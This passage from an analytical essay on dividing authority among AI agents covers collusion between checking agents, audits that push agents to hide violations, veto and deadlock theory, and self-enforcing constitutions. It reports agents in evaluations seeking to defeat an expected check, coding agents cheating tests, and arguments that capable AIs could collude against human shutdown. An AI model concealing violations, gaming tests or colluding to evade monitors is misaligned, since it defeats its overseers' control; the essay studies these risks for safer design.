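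The saving disappears if B1 and B2 cooperate. They could compare findings, let only one report and split the 70, which would bring the company's cost back to 52.5. Laffont and Martimort's argument relies on the regulators acting separately and on the principal being able to commit to its rewards in advance. Two copies of one model in a shared workspace are closer to a single checker than to two separate ones. The checkers also need separate information, which the access restrictions in Waites's writing system provide to some extent. Giving two reviewers the same file would not.

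### When audits encourage concealment

The calculations so far assume that an audit finds any violation that exists. In an October working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) drop that assumption. In their model, an agent chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to put into hiding the violation, while the provider chooses the audits and the scoring. They find that stronger auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining ones better hidden.

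This follows because an agent hides a violation only when hiding reduces its expected fine by more than hiding costs. Suppose one agent would gain 5 from a violation and another would gain 10. The fine is 40, and either agent can spend 3 to halve the chance that an audit detects its violation. At an audit rate of 10%, the expected fine is 4. Hiding would save only 2, so both agents violate the rule openly. At 20%, the expected fine is 8, and hiding saves 4. The first agent now stops, because even a hidden violation would cost it 7, including the expected fine. The second would still make a net gain of 3, so it continues but hides the violation.

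Violations have halved, but the chance of catching the one that remains is still 10%, despite twice as many audits. The expected number of detections has therefore also halved, from 0.2 to 0.1. It would also have halved if the audits had deterred nobody and both agents had become better at hiding. So a company can't tell from a falling number of detections how much misconduct it has prevented.

Gans and Holden start from a standard result in the economics of enforcement: a large enough penalty allows inspections to be rare. With people, this has limits, since nobody can pay more than they own and employees can quit. The provider of an AI agent writes the training objective, including the size of its penalties, so it can go further. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can then deter every type of agent in the model under these conditions:

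- evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it;
- the agent can't learn in advance which actions the provider will audit;
- the provider can make the penalty in the agent's objective large enough.

For example, if a violation is worth 10, the provider audits 1% of actions and hiding can destroy at most half the evidence, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 to deter it. But if the agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 6, it gains 4 from the violation whatever the penalty is, so the provider has to make erasure more costly or the violation less attractive.

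One way to do the latter is to give credit for stopping. Market Business News's summary of the paper describes an agent that faces an impossible task and gets credit only for completing it. If the worst penalty is losing that credit, the agent loses nothing by trying an unauthorised route. In the example above, a credit of 5 for honestly reporting that the task can't be done would beat the 4 for violating the rule and erasing the evidence.

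Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's internal grader made no such check. This is consistent with the prediction that expected oversight can encourage concealment, but it isn't an independent test, because Gans and Holden published their model after the incident and partly to explain it.

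The model in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* also supports the need for unpredictable audits. In it, a principal hides from an AI whether a task is real or a test. If nine tasks in ten are tests, an agent that misbehaves whenever it gets the chance will usually do so in a test. The uncertainty can expose some misaligned agents and deter others from misbehaving, but only if agents can't recognise a test.

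The condition about penalties seems the least likely to hold for current models. A penalty in training deters a violation only if the resulting agent behaves as though it expects the penalty. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents could pass tests by cheating, for example by writing code that handled only the tested cases. A stated threat of review deterred only one of the preregistered models, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped this kind of cheating in all of them. A theory based on penalties would predict almost the reverse. The result also contrasts with Jing's benchmark, where models whose prompt stated the rule still permitted most dangerous operations. The experiment doesn't refute the economic model, because it tested a threat in the prompt rather than large penalties in training and its agents worked alone, but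 it gives some reason to doubt the model's assumption about incentives.

Someone also has to act on what an audit finds. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, show that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, especially when people must review the flagged cases. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 transfers, catches four of the five bad ones and wrongly flags 50 good ones. A person who has time to review only 20 of the 54 flagged transfers, and picks them at random, will find one or two bad ones on average.

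### Drexler's argument that collusion is avoidable

Some proposals for controlling very capable AI systems rely on the systems checking one another, which would fail if they all colluded. Eric Drexler argues that designers can avoid such collusion. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made the case for systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. He developed this case in a 2022 essay, *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion*, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates it.

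The argument starts from collusion among people, which gets harder as the number of participants grows and as their abilities, knowledge and roles differ more. Suppose a laboratory asks ten AI systems whether a proposed design is safe. To deceive the laboratory, all ten have to give compatible false answers, and a single system that exposes the falsehood can ruin the plan. The designers can reward systems for exposing falsehoods, block communication, erase memories between tasks and train some systems specifically to find faults in the others' work.

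As with shared error, adding systems helps only to the extent that they decide independently. If ten reviewers decide independently and each would go along with a deception 90% of the time, all ten would go along with it only about 35% of the time. With ten copies that always make the same choice, that probability stays at 90%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. In his example, one AI designs a machine and another checks the design. The designer commits to sharing its eventual gains with any checker that lets the design through, and the checker verifies that commitment by analysing the designer. This amounts to Tirole's side deal, except that the parties need no shared history or outside enforcement.

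Similar systems might coordinate with less sophisticated reasoning. In the earlier exchange of approvals, with b = 10 and c = 4, if A and B meet only once and can't communicate, A should refuse by conventional reasoning, because its choice has no effect on B's and refusing saves 4. But if A and B are copies of one model, A may treat its own choice as evidence about B's.

Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice with probability q. Approving is worth qb − c to A, while refusing is worth (1 − q)b. Approving looks better if q is above (1 + c/b)/2, which is 0.7 here. Rotating partners doesn't change this threshold if all the partners are copies. Audits raise it, and at a 30% audit rate c exceeds b, so refusing looks better even if A is certain that B will make the same choice.

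Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it recommends refusal even between copies. Evidential decision theory can recommend approval because it considers what the choice indicates. Researchers have begun to test whether language models reason in either way in practice, using models from one family.

### Which premises matter most

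Much of the disagreement is about whether designers can give the systems opposed interests. If B gains exactly what A loses from a report, no side deal can make both better off. The bonus in Tirole's model applies this idea in practice, and because some of the side payment is lost, a bonus of 70 is enough to cancel a gain of 100. Critics reply that very capable systems would have something else to trade. For example, both might be better able to achieve their goals if humans couldn't shut them down, so cooperating against humans would benefit both, whatever the company pays for reports. On this view, designers would have to control the systems' overall goals, which is much harder than setting a bonus.

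The critics' argument holds only if the systems have goals beyond their current task. A system that only predicts whether an invoice is genuine may have no use for a share of future gains. Defenders of Drexler's position emphasise this point, which seems fairly strong for narrow tools with no memory but is weaker for agents that work for weeks, keep notes and are rewarded for long-term results.

Yudkowsky's example also requires the checker to verify the designer's commitment. This could be impossible for systems that can't read each other's internals, although a rough prediction may be enough when the systems are copies. Drexler's argument requires, among other things, that at least one system reports the deception and that people can recognise the report as true. If two systems disagree about a design that no human understands, the laboratory may be unable to tell an honest report from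 attempted sabotage.

Drexler argues persuasively that some arrangements would make collusion very difficult. His argument is much less reassuring about the payment company, where two agents running on one model share a workspace and work together for months. The company could make collusion less likely by running the agents on different models, separating their information and auditing often enough that they would not gain from trading favours.

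Some tasks can also be set up so that honesty matters less. If the worker has to supply a mathematical proof, a simple program can check every step, so a colluding worker and reviewer can waste time but can't get an invalid proof accepted. Payments are harder to check this way, since no program can prove from an invoice alone that the goods arrived.

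## Theory of vetoes: errors, blocked decisions and deadlock

Even unbribed reviewers make mistakes. Adding a reviewer with a veto lets fewer bad transfers through, but it also blocks more good ones and gives one more agent the power to halt payments. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have each worked out part of this trade-off.

### What another reviewer buys and costs

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied how organisations combine the judgements of fallible people. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where approval by any one unit is enough. A polyarchy is a case of authority replication. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) derives the basic result for two reviewers, which is that hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones.

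Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended this to a committee of n members that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. If each member independently approves with probability p, the committee accepts with probability

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j members approve.

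Suppose the payment company has three reviewers. Each misses 10% of bad transfers and vetoes 5% of good ones, so p is 0.1 for a bad transfer and 0.95 for a good one. If all three must approve:

- a bad transfer passes with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%;
- a good transfer passes with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so the reviewers block 14.3% of good transfers.

If two approvals are enough, the cases where exactly two reviewers approve count as well:

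- a bad transfer passes with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%;
- a good transfer passes with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993, so the reviewers block 0.7%.

Which rule is better depends on how common bad transfers are and how much they cost. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transfers are bad. Requiring the third approval stops 2.7 more bad transfers and blocks about 1,340 more good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad transfer costs the company more than about 500 times as much as blocking a good one. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the worse the mix of projects, the more approvals the best rule requires.

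All of these figures assume that the reviewers err independently. Now suppose that 5% of bad transfers fool all three reviewers at once, perhaps because they run on the same model, while each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10%. Let m be a reviewer's miss rate on the other 95% of bad transfers, where the errors are still independent. Then

0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10, so m ≈ 0.053.

Under unanimity, the share of bad transfers that passes is now

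0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. That is some fifty times as many as before, although no individual reviewer has become any worse.

| Approvals needed | Bad transfers that pass, independent errors | Bad transfers that pass, 5% fool everyone | Good transfers that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |

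The shared error also weakens the case for unanimity. The third approval now stops only 0.75 more bad transfers in 10,000, so requiring it is worthwhile only if a bad transfer costs at least about 1,800 times as much as a blocked good one. Even with ten reviewers and a unanimity rule, 5% of bad transfers would still pass, and the reviewers would block 40% of the good ones. Free evaluations would make error-free selection easy, as Sah and Stiglitz remark, but only if errors are independent.

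The 5% figure is illustrative, but experimenters have measured how often real models share errors. Shared errors can also reduce the number of good transfers that reviewers block. If the three reviewers always vetoed the same good transfers, requiring unanimity would block 5% of them instead of 14.3%.

The company can reduce the work by reviewing in sequence and stopping at the first veto. A bad transfer then needs 1.11 reviews on average, but a good one still needs 2.85, so the reduction is small if most transfers are good. Sequential review is also slower. Even with simultaneous review, a transfer that needs everyone's approval must wait for the slowest reviewer, and language models can be very slow. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three models worked on competition mathematics problems. The fastest took 5.8 seconds per round and the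 slowest 370.6, and the same model wasn't always slowest across the experiments.

Sah and Stiglitz also take each reviewer's error rates as fixed, though they acknowledge that these rates may depend on how the organisation works. A reviewer that knows two others will check the same transfer may check it less carefully, which would make the extra approvals less effective than the table suggests.

### When veto holders want different things

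The members of Sah and Stiglitz's committees have the same goal and differ only in judgement. The political scientist George Tsebelis studied decision-makers with different goals. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The winset of the status quo is the set of changes that every veto player prefers to it. If the winset is empty, the status quo cannot change.

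Suppose that A, B and C must all agree to change the company's daily limit on automatic payments, which is now $40,000. A's ideal limit is $100,000 and B's is $60,000, and each agent prefers whichever limit is closer to its ideal. A would therefore accept anything between $40,000 and $160,000, and B anything between $40,000 and $80,000, so the two could agree only within B's range.

The effect of adding C depends on its ideal limit. If C's ideal is $50,000, it accepts only limits between $40,000 and $60,000, and the winset shrinks to that range. If C's ideal is $30,000, it opposes any increase while the others oppose any cut, so the winset is empty. In general, adding a veto player can shrink the winset but never enlarge it, because the new player can only rule changes out. The winset also tends to be smaller when the veto players' ideals are further apart.

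Counting vetoes can therefore be misleading. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that a veto player whose ideal lies between those of the others makes no difference, and calls such a player "absorbed". A fourth agent that wanted a limit of $70,000 would accept every change that both A and B accept. A copy of B with the same instructions would also be absorbed if it applied them consistently. If its decisions varied from run to run, as those of the models in Jing's tests did, it could still block changes at random.

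An empty winset makes a system stable. If someone manipulates A into wanting a limit of $500,000, the limit stays at $40,000 because C still objects. But C would also block an increase if the company's suppliers doubled their prices and both A and B recognised that the old limit no longer worked. The same rule can therefore block necessary changes as well as dangerous ones. This is why Tsebelis declines to call policy stability good or bad in general, as the answer depends on whether one likes the status quo.

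A majority rule makes change easier. If two votes were enough, A and B could raise the limit to anything below $80,000 without C. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Community, where governments had in practice decided by unanimity. The Single European Act, signed in the 1980s, introduced qualified majority voting, and the member states then passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. This fits the theory, but the governments that gave up their vetoes presumably also wanted a single market more than before, so the voting rule may not be the only cause.

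Majority rule can be unstable when agents decide several things at once. Tsebelis describes three legislators who set the defence and social security budgets together. Unless their ideal budgets lie on a straight line, every budget they could adopt has an alternative that a majority prefers. Three agents voting on two settings at once could in principle keep overturning their own decisions, which would be a livelock. Rules about who may propose changes, and how often, would limit this.

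Paralysis can also make the institution less stable. Tsebelis argues that where a political system can't change policy, people may replace the government or the regime, or judges and officials may start making policy themselves. The Polish parliament, where a single deputy could veto legislation, is the best-known historical case of paralysis. In the payment company, a manager tired of C's objections might take away its veto, or give A direct access to the account.

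The theory assumes that veto players know what they want and don't change their minds during the negotiation. Language models often change their answers after reading one another's arguments, so a winset calculated from the agents' initial positions may be a poor guide to what they eventually accept.

### How the default action decides who gains

The examples so far assumed that the limit stays at $40,000 if the agents disagree, but other defaults are possible. Tsebelis notes that "default solution" is a more accurate term than "status quo", because failing to agree may leave everyone with something other than the current policy. Suppose again that the ideals of A, B and C are $100,000, $60,000 and $30,000, and that each has a veto.

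| If the agents fail to agree | Limits that all three prefer to this |
| --- | --- |
| The limit stays at $40,000 | None |
| Automatic payments stop | Between $0 and $60,000 |
| The limit rises to $200,000 | Between $0 and $200,000 |

If automatic payments stop by default, C loses least from a deadlock, because its ideal is closest to zero. C can propose its ideal of $30,000 and refuse everything else, and A and B would rather accept than have no automatic payments. If the limit rises to $200,000 by default, A loses least and can hold out for $100,000 in the same way. The agents' vetoes and preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default decides much of the outcome, even if the agents never deadlock.

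The same is true of individual transfers. If unanswered transfers lapse, B can block them by staying silent. If they go through, A benefits whenever B is slow, so A has a reason to make its requests slow to review. Referring unanswered transfers to a person avoids both problems, as long as the person has time to read them all.

Sah and Stiglitz's framework also gives a rough way to choose the default. Letting an unreviewed transfer through is better if

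(share of bad transfers) × (cost of a bad one) < (share of good transfers) × (benefit of a good one).

If one transfer in 100 is bad, approving by default at the deadline is better than refusing as long as a bad transfer costs less than 99 times what a good one is worth. However, bad transfers are probably more common among those that reach the deadline, which favours refusing by default. Reviewers probably take longer over suspicious transfers, and an agent that knows silence means approval may send more of them.

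### Deadlock by waiting in a circle

Agents can also block each other even when all of them want the transfer to go ahead, for example when B and C are each waiting for the other. Such a deadlock requires all four of Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani's conditions, so removing any one prevents it.

| Condition | In the payment company | A remedy that removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive control | Only B can approve, and only C can read the balance | Give B its own read-only view of the balance |
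| Holding while waiting | B keeps the transfer open until it knows the balance, and C keeps the account closed until B approves | A timeout, after which B hands the transfer back and C cancels its request |
| No pre-emption | Nobody can make C report the balance or take the transfer away from B | An arbiter with the power to do so |
| Circular wait | B waits for C while C waits for B | A fixed order, in which C always reports the balance before B starts its review |

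A fixed order is usually the least burdensome remedy, because it needs no monitoring and takes no power away from anyone. But the designer has to know a task's steps in advance, which can be difficult when agents plan their own work.

Timeouts don't require this knowledge, but they can turn a deadlock into a livelock. If B and C both give up after ten minutes and immediately start again, they can block each other again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives a similar example from warehouses, where two machines that want the same shelf keep backing away to let the other go first. Having each agent wait a random time before retrying makes a repeat less likely. If software enforces the timeout by taking the transfer away from B, the timeout is also a form of pre-emption.

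An arbiter can resolve deadlocks that nobody foresaw, but it needs authority of its own to do so. If it can order C to pay without B's approval, the arbiter and C can make a payment together, and B's veto no longer protects the account. An arbiter that could demand the balance from C or assign the transfer to another reviewer, but not approve anything itself, would be safer.

If reviewer B simply objects, a fixed order does not remove the objection. A timeout can end the dispute, but only by triggering the default action, and an arbiter can end it only with the power to overrule B.

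### The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson result

A timeout treats an agent that hasn't answered as if it had stopped, but the agent may only be slow. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson showed in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that this uncertainty limits what any protocol can guarantee.

They considered a group of computers that have to agree on one value, such as "pay" or "refuse". A protocol should ensure that no two computers decide differently (agreement) and that those still running eventually decide (termination). It also can't simply choose the same value every time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no protocol can guarantee all of this if:

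- every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes or on how slowly a computer works;
- the computers have no clocks that would let them detect that another one has stopped;
- one computer may stop permanently without warning;
- each computer is deterministic, which means that its state and the message it receives fully determine its next step.

The proof starts from a situation where both decisions are still possible. It shows that an unlucky sequence of delays can always lead to another such situation, so the group may never decide.

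Suppose three reviewers decide by majority. One has voted to pay, one has voted to refuse, and the third is silent. The other two can't tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. If they wait for it and it has stopped, they wait forever. If they decide without it and it was only slow, it may already have counted all three votes and acted on the opposite decision.

The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement in every possible run. It does not imply that AI agents will usually fail to agree, because the runs that go on forever may be extremely unlikely. Designers can also avoid the theorem's limit by changing its assumptions. Some protocols use random choices and reach a decision with probability 1. Others assume that delays eventually stay within some limit. Language models' answers are often random too, but that alone doesn't provide a guarantee, because randomised protocols make their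 random choices in a carefully specified way.

The theorem covers every deterministic procedure, so more intelligent agents can't get around it. But it doesn't explain why agents argue endlessly, because it assumes that every computer follows the protocol and will accept any of the proposed values. It therefore doesn't cover a reviewer that understands a proposal and rejects it, or one that keeps changing its position.

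Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean for agents that change their answers. In their example, three agents answer a mathematics question with 17, 17 and 13. The majority is wrong, and after the agents read each other's reasoning, the answers become 13, 17 and 13. Aegean therefore looks for lasting agreement instead of accepting the first majority. The 1985 result doesn't apply to it because it assumes that message delays are eventually bounded. It also requires later answers to be at least as good as earlier ones, instead of requiring every agent to decide on the same value.

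The guarantee about quality depends on the strong assumption that an agent shown other agents' answers can match the best of them. Ruan and colleagues' data offer mixed support for this. On a test of general knowledge, the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, rose from 43% to 79% after it saw the other agents' answers. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, rose only from 62% to 63% and changed one answer in 100, which suggests that it ignored better answers.

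The payment company avoids most of this problem because one program, the bank's software, decides whether an approval arrived in time, so the agents don't have to agree on it. But all payments stop if that program stops running.

### Workflows that cannot deadlock

Designers can also rule out circular waits in advance. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, present a language for doing this. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. Their method works as follows:

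1. The designer writes a single workflow for the whole group. Each message is one statement that names both its sender and its receiver, and each choice or loop names the one agent that controls it.
2. Software derives a separate program for each agent, containing only the steps that involve it.
3. Whenever an agent makes a choice, its program automatically tells every other agent that the choice might affect.
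4. The agents run their own programs and send messages through queues that preserve their order.

Bollig and colleagues use an example workflow to show why the automatic messages are needed. A planner decides whether its plan needs review. If it does, the planner sends the plan to both a reviewer and an executor, and an orchestrator combines their responses. The executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. If the orchestrator took the first message to arrive, it could then get stuck, because the workflow requires it to read the review first. The planner therefore automatically sends the orchestrator a message that a review is coming.

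The payment company's deadlock can't occur in such a workflow. The designer has to put C's report of the balance either before or after B's approval, so the two can't wait for each other. Every step that receives a message also has a matching step that sends it. Bollig and colleagues prove that, from any point in a run, the agents have some way to complete it. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

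But the agents may never finish, even if they always have a way to. Suppose the workflow has A revise a transfer until B approves it. This loop is free of deadlock, because B could approve the next version, but B might go on asking for changes forever. The proof treats each model's answer as unpredictable and assumes that every loop ends. Bollig and colleagues leave for future work the case where a model call never returns.

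In their main example, two language models each assess whether a patient has a condition such as sepsis. They exchange verdicts and reasons and reconsider until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. If they still disagree, the workflow returns "unknown", its default action. Under the theorem, this still counts as finishing correctly, even though the models never agreed.

A deadlock-free workflow can still be unsafe. In the planner's workflow, the executor can carry out the plan before the reviewer has read it, so the review can affect the final summary but can't stop the action. To prevent this, the designer has to specify that the executor waits for approval, and the derived programs will then preserve that order.

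Bollig and colleagues also let language models write workflows while the system was running. They gave six models two arithmetic expressions to split among three calculator agents, and ran each model five times per expression. One expression included a division by zero, which was supposed to make the answer to the whole expression 0. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all 10 runs, but only 6 gave the right answer. The other 4 set only the division to 0 and returned −10. Three of the smaller models never produced a valid workflow. The test was tiny and the models are now old, but it shows that a workflow can be free of deadlock and still give the wrong answer.

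The guarantee covers only the messages in the workflow. If two agents use tools that lock the same files, one tool may wait for a file that the other holds. The proof doesn't cover this case because it treats each tool call as a single step that returns a result. The designer would still need a fixed order for locking those files, or a timeout.

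## Why some divisions of authority last: theory and the human record

The rules that keep a workflow from deadlocking last only until somebody changes them. The payment company can lock its agents out of the policy file, but a manager can still edit it. Countries have a harder version of this problem, because no higher authority can make a government follow its constitution. Political scientists therefore ask when a division of authority is self-enforcing, meaning that those with the power to break it are better off respecting it.

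### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups, and the violation fails only if both resist.

Suppose the ruler can seize 6 from the merchants, from the farmers, or from both. Each group then decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to resist. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 2. If both resist, the seizure fails and the ruler loses office. If only one resists, the seizure succeeds and that group has given up 2 for nothing. The table gives the merchants' payoff first and the farmers' second.

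| Who resists | Ruler robs both groups | Ruler robs only the merchants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Only the merchants | −8, −6 | −8, 0 |
| Only the farmers | −6, −8 | −6, −2 |
| Neither | −6, −6 | −6, 0 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each does best by doing whatever the other does. Let p be the probability that one group assigns to the other's resisting. Resistance is worthwhile if

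2p + 8(1 − p) < 6, or p > 1/3.

A ruler who expects both groups to resist won't try, and a ruler who expects both to submit will. Either expectation can sustain itself.

Robbing only the merchants is safer for the ruler. The farmers lose 2 by resisting and nothing by staying passive, so they stay passive. The merchants can foresee this, so they submit. The same problem could arise in the payment company. If a manager cancels B's veto without permission, C's job is unaffected, but the safeguard survives only if C refuses to pay without B's approval.

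The farmers may still help if they expect to be next. Suppose that if they don't help now, all resistance collapses, and in every later round the ruler picks one group at random and robs it. This costs the farmers an average of 3 per round. With δ again as the weight of the next round relative to this one, helping is worthwhile if

2 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4.

The ruler can raise this threshold by sharing the proceeds. If the group that escapes receives 1 each time, the farmers lose 3 by helping now (2 from helping and the 1 they would have received) and avoid an average loss of only 2.5 per round later, so δ must be at least 0.55. If the ruler can convince the farmers that they will never be the victims, no value of δ is high enough to make them help.

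Cason and Mui (2015) tested this divide-and-conquer strategy with people in *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*. In their laboratory game, a leader could take money from a victim and share it with a beneficiary. The victim and beneficiary successfully resisted together 15% of the time when their communication was restricted, and 58% when they could write freely. Cason and Mui found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-conquer in another experiment, with small groups making each decision instead of individuals. So people can overcome divide-and-conquer by communicating freely, although they often failed even then.

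If designers of AI systems block messages between agents to prevent collusion in fraud, they also remove a channel that B and C could use to organise a refusal.

### A line that everyone can see

Since resistance depends on p, two groups can both regard an act as a breach and still not resist. Suppose the constitution forbids "unreasonable" taxes. The merchants consider a new tax unreasonable but see only a 20% chance that the farmers will agree and act, and the farmers think the same about the merchants, so neither group resists. If the constitution instead forbids any tax that parliament has not approved, each group might put the chance at 90%, and both would resist.

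Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, which produced a Declaration of Rights listing things a king could not lawfully do. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to any setting where ordinary people punish offenders, for example by refusing to deal with them. They argue that people can coordinate such punishment only around a shared standard of what deserves it, and that the standard must be clear, stable, open and general.

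A clear rule can fail if only the victim can see the breach. Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006) models a ruler who divides money among many citizens and can lose office only if enough of them protest. When each citizen sees only their own share and small protests go unnoticed, every equilibrium leaves the citizens with nothing. Regular elections can solve this because everyone knows when the next one is due and notices if the ruler cancels it.

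Similarly, the payment company could publish, on the first of each month, how many planted bad invoices B had caught. The invoices could still arrive at random, so B couldn't prepare for them, but everyone would notice a missing report.

In Fearon's model, when there are no elections and citizens see only a noisy signal of what the ruler did, they must sometimes rebel against a ruler who has behaved well. Otherwise, a dishonest ruler could blame every bad result on bad luck. A reviewer with imperfect evidence faces a similar trade-off, since one that never raises a false alarm probably misses many real problems.

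### Means and motive

Madison's condition was that each office needs both the means and a motive to resist the others. In this model, the means correspond to how much an office loses by resisting and whether resistance can work, and the motive corresponds to what it would lose by giving in. The farmers in the table have the means to stop the seizure but no immediate motive. If resisting lowered a group's payoff by 7 instead of 2, the merchants would have a motive but inadequate means, and would submit even if they were sure of the farmers' support.

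The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, gave the national government authority without the means to exercise it. According to Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, the government had no reliable revenue of its own and depended on the states for money, which made it virtually impossible to enforce federal measures against them. A reviewing agent would be in a similar position if the agent it reviews controlled its computing budget.

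A side can also lose the means to protect itself when membership changes. Before the Civil War, the United States tried to keep the number of slave states and free states equal, which gave each side a veto in the Senate. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that this "balance rule" reassured the South that the national government would not attack slavery, and discouraged most Northerners from putting effort into attempts that would fail anyway. But every new territory threatened the balance. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved it, and attempts at another compromise in 1861 failed.

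Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on the issue of slavery. A veto that kept the peace also protected slavery, which shows that a stable division of authority can be a terrible one. For AI systems, the practical worry is that adding agents can upset a balance of votes or vetoes even if nobody changes a rule.

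### What fraud cases show about collusion

The best-known data on colluding employees come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate fraud. The latest edition of its study, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. ACFE reports that frauds by three or more people had a median loss almost six times that of frauds by one person.

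One would expect this if separation of duties stops individuals but fails against groups, but also if large thefts need more people. Seniority complicates the comparison too. ACFE reports that the median loss from frauds by owners and executives was more than nine times that from frauds by ordinary employees, and executives may find it easier to recruit accomplices.

A further problem is that ACFE finds its cases by surveying its members about frauds they know of, as ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* (2024) explains about the previous edition. The survey may miss groups that stole too little to attract an investigator, which would make losses from collusion look larger than they are. It also misses groups that hid a huge theft perfectly, which would have the opposite effect.

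Most importantly for system designers, the data leave out the frauds that separation prevented. Suppose a two-person rule stops 95 of every 100 people who would otherwise steal alone, and the other five find an accomplice. Every fraud in the case files would then involve collusion, so the rule would look useless.

### How long constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* estimates that more than half of written constitutions will not last twenty years. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, put the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

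If every constitution faced the same risk each year, a half-life of sixteen years would imply an annual risk of about 4.2%, and fewer than one constitution in 5,000 would last 200 years. The United States constitution has lasted longer than that. It may have been extraordinarily lucky, but more plausibly the risk differs a lot between constitutions.

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and James Melton use data going back to the eighteenth century to study what explains the difference. They argue that design matters as well as circumstances such as war and political crisis. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups helped to write them, if they are reasonably easy to amend and if the text is detailed. The first of these fits Weingast's model, because groups that helped to set a limit are more likely to recognise a breach of it. Ease of amendment helps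 because people who can change a rule have less need to overthrow it.

Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, add that a lasting constitution lowers the stakes of politics for ordinary citizens and elites. In the worked example, this would mean limiting what a ruler can seize, so holding office matters less. An AI designer can do this by capping the size of any one payment.

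The averages exaggerate how unstable most countries are. Suppose one country keeps a constitution for 200 years while another goes through ten in the same period. Ten of the eleven constitutions lasted an average of 20 years, but the 200-year constitution was in force for half of the years in the sample. Countries also tend to write constitutions after wars and revolutions, so a short life may reflect the crisis more than the text. And a constitution can survive on paper when nobody obeys it, just as B can keep approving invoices for months after it stops reading them.

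### The liberum veto

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, is the standard example of a division of authority that lasted even though it often stopped the legislature from passing laws. Under the liberum veto, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had already passed. Deputies had long aimed at unanimity, but in 1652 one man's objection broke up a session for the first time, and others followed his example. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

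A rule that lets any one deputy block a decision is fragile. If each of 150 deputies independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. Rival nobles and foreign powers also paid deputies to object, which was cheaper than bribing the majority they would have needed in an ordinary vote.

The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a temporary league whose Sejm decided by majority. One such Sejm adopted the constitution of 1791, which abolished the liberum veto, but Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country by 1795.

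The veto was probably not the only cause of this collapse, since powerful neighbours benefited from a weak Poland and helped keep it weak. Historians also remember the liberum veto because the country disappeared, and they give much less attention to unanimous bodies that worked. The example is more useful as a warning about how much a single veto can cancel. If B's objection to one transfer cancelled all of that week's payments, even a very low rate of mistaken vetoes could stop the company from operating.

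### Which human mechanisms carry over to AI agents

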